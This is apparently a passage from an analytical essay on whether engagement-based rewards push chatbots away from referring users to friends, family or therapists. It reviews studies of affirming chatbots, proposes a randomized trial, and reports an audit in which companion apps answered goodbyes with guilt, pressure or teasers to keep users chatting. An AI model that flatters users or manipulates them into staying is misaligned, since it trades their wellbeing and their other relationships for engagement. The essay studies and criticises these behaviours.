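A longer experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters with an affirming, neutral or challenging version. They rated how inclined they were to take problems to people close to them and to the chatbot. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller in the affirming group than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). The affirming group was also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20), but spent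 as much time with other people as the neutral group did (d = −0.03).

The last result matters most for displacement because it is the only one of the three about what people did. People can feel that a chatbot understands them nearly as well as their friends do and still see their friends as often. The change in inclination also appeared early and stayed about the same, which looks more like people deciding that the affirming chatbot was good company than gradually withdrawing from friends. But three weeks may be too short for a withdrawal to show.

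The researchers also included a group without a chatbot, but it completed only the first and last surveys, while the other groups reported their social time and satisfaction weekly. The result therefore shows the effect of adding flattery to a chatbot, but not how the chatbot itself affects people's time with friends. Because the researchers fixed the number of conversations, the experiment also can't show whether people who saw their friends more would have chatted less.

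Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weak social ties. This is some evidence against the idea that only isolated users are at risk, although a general sample contains few people who depend heavily on a chatbot.

In another experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one, which made their friends seem like more effort. They chose it mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. This gives some reason to doubt Sotala's hope that users would leave a manipulative chatbot for a more wholesome one, though the trial was short.

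### When there is nobody to call

The penalty for a referral is proportional to the chance that the user acts on it. According to its title, a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that the advice does not improve their wellbeing. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which people adopted moral advice from AI less often when the AI justified it badly. The woman is therefore probably more likely to act on a referral that explains why her sister could help.

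Participants in the three-week experiment reported stronger intentions to act on advice from the affirming chatbot than from the others. If people follow through on such intentions, they might be unusually likely to follow a good referral from a flattering chatbot, and a reward for use would penalize that referral more heavily. In the experiment, however, the affirming chatbot's advice focused more on the user and less on other people than the other chatbots' advice did.

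Advice to call someone, unlike advice to sleep more, requires another person. *Engagement-Optimized Care* interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and followed some of them through diaries, focus groups and a final interview. For most, the chatbot supplemented other support rather than replacing it. They used it, for example, when a therapist was unavailable, or for worries that seemed too small or shameful to take to a friend. Several had stopped therapy because of the cost. One participant said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't."

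Referring a user to someone who isn't available doesn't reduce the user's chatbot use, so it doesn't lower the reward. A chatbot could recommend therapy every day to someone who can't afford it and still get the same reward.

Other participants had friends but didn't want to burden them. Simply suggesting that they call a friend would probably fail too, but a chatbot that helped them write a short message asking to talk might succeed.

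Even a successful referral can take a long time to affect chatbot use. The interview study cites an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in the United States. If the woman joins a waiting list today, waits that long and talks to nobody else meanwhile, the counsellor replaces none of her chatbot use in the first 30 days, so a 30-day reward doesn't penalize the referral. Sending her to her sister, who can answer the phone tonight, lowers the reward more.

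Once counselling starts, it may also replace less chatbot use than the 30-day example assumed. If she skipped the chatbot only on the day of a weekly session, she would lose about 3.4 active days in a month instead of 9. At 40% take-up, the referral would reduce active days by 1.4 on average. The interviews suggest that some people use chatbots between sessions. But the researchers recruited only people who were still using a chatbot for support, so the sample would exclude anyone who had found enough help elsewhere and stopped.

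To measure displacement properly, researchers could assign the strength of the referral at random. Everyone who described a problem like the woman's would get an ordinary suggestion to talk to someone, and half would also get help choosing a person and writing the first message. This avoids withholding referrals from people in distress. A month later, the researchers would compare chatbot use and ask who had contacted someone. The use lost per handoff would be

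S − H = (use in the ordinary group − use in the helped group) / (share who contacted someone in the helped group − share in the ordinary group)

If 10% of the ordinary group and 40% of the helped group contacted someone, and the helped group was active on 2.7 fewer days, each additional user who contacted someone would have been active on 2.7 / 0.3 = 9 fewer days. This calculation is valid only if the extra help changes use solely by leading users to contact someone. If some users left because they found the help pushy, the estimate would be too high.

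The trial would need to be large if few people took up the help. With the standard deviation of 10 days used earlier, about 215 users per group would be enough to detect a difference of 2.7 days. If the help raised contact by only 5 percentage points, the difference would be 0.45 days, and each group would need about 7,700 users.

### Keeping people who are about to leave

If people who turn to others use a chatbot less, a chatbot might also gain by making it harder for them to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion app and then said it was leaving, 200 times on each of six apps. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies tried to hold the user back through guilt, pressure or curiosity. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI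 and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, never did this.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot replied with a neutral farewell or one of the tactics, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

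| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
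| Hints at something more to tell | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back physically | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |

All five tactics kept people longer. The strongest, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", produced many times more messages than the neutral farewell, but only because people almost never wrote again after the neutral one. It added 82 seconds to a 15-minute conversation. People stayed out of curiosity or to object, not because they enjoyed the conversation more. In a sample of people who replied to one of the tactics, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

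A continuation label would still reward these replies. People sent an average of 0.23 messages after the neutral farewell, so at most 23% of them wrote anything, and that farewell would get a label of zero at least 77% of the time. A reward for return visits might not favour the tactics, because three of them made people significantly more inclined to abandon the app. Only the hint at something more to tell kept people much longer without measurably increasing that inclination. However, these ratings came from people imagining an app, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone came back.

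The audit gives little support to the idea that the apps learned these replies by being rewarded for keeping users in conversation. The most effective tactic made up only 16% of the manipulative replies, while the most common, complaining that the user was leaving too soon, gained 27 seconds. Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps, although the company published experiments on rewarding continued conversation. Its 2025 chatbots may have been trained differently from its 2023 ones. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from optimization, developers' instructions or fine-tuning. Characters that imitate clingy people in fiction would also produce such replies.

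Companies can also discourage users from leaving without involving the model. Shen and colleagues report that Character.AI's account deletion page warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared".

Delaying a goodbye also doesn't always keep a user from turning to someone else. If the woman has decided to phone her sister, staying another minute and a half out of curiosity won't usually stop her, though it might matter if she was already nervous about the call.

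### What the user would have done otherwise

When a chatbot keeps a user from turning to another person, the harm depends on what that person would have offered. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* argues that any claim about the effects of chatbots needs a comparison with what the user would otherwise have done. Its example is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), whose two main experiments had 1,604 participants. People who discussed a conflict with a flattering chatbot became less willing to make amends than those who used an unflattering one. In one experiment, the researchers had instructed the unflattering chatbot to regard the user as in the wrong. A user who went to their sister instead might well find that she took their side more firmly than either chatbot.

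Tappin also describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, and the other two activities did not reduce it. So if the woman would otherwise have spent the evening alone, the chatbot may have done her good. The experiment did not test a conversation with a friend or relative, which is the comparison that matters for a referral.

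The reward discourages a referral most strongly when the user has someone they would really turn to, which is also when missing the referral harms them most. If no one is available, missing it does them little harm. The match is imperfect, because a relative who makes things worse can displace chatbot use just as a helpful one can.

Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, including experiments in which people give up a platform for a while. If chatbot users who stopped for a month spent more time talking to friends, chatbots and friends would be substitutes, and referring users to friends would probably reduce chatbot use. If they watched more television instead, the substitution would be weaker than assumed, and so would the penalty on referral.
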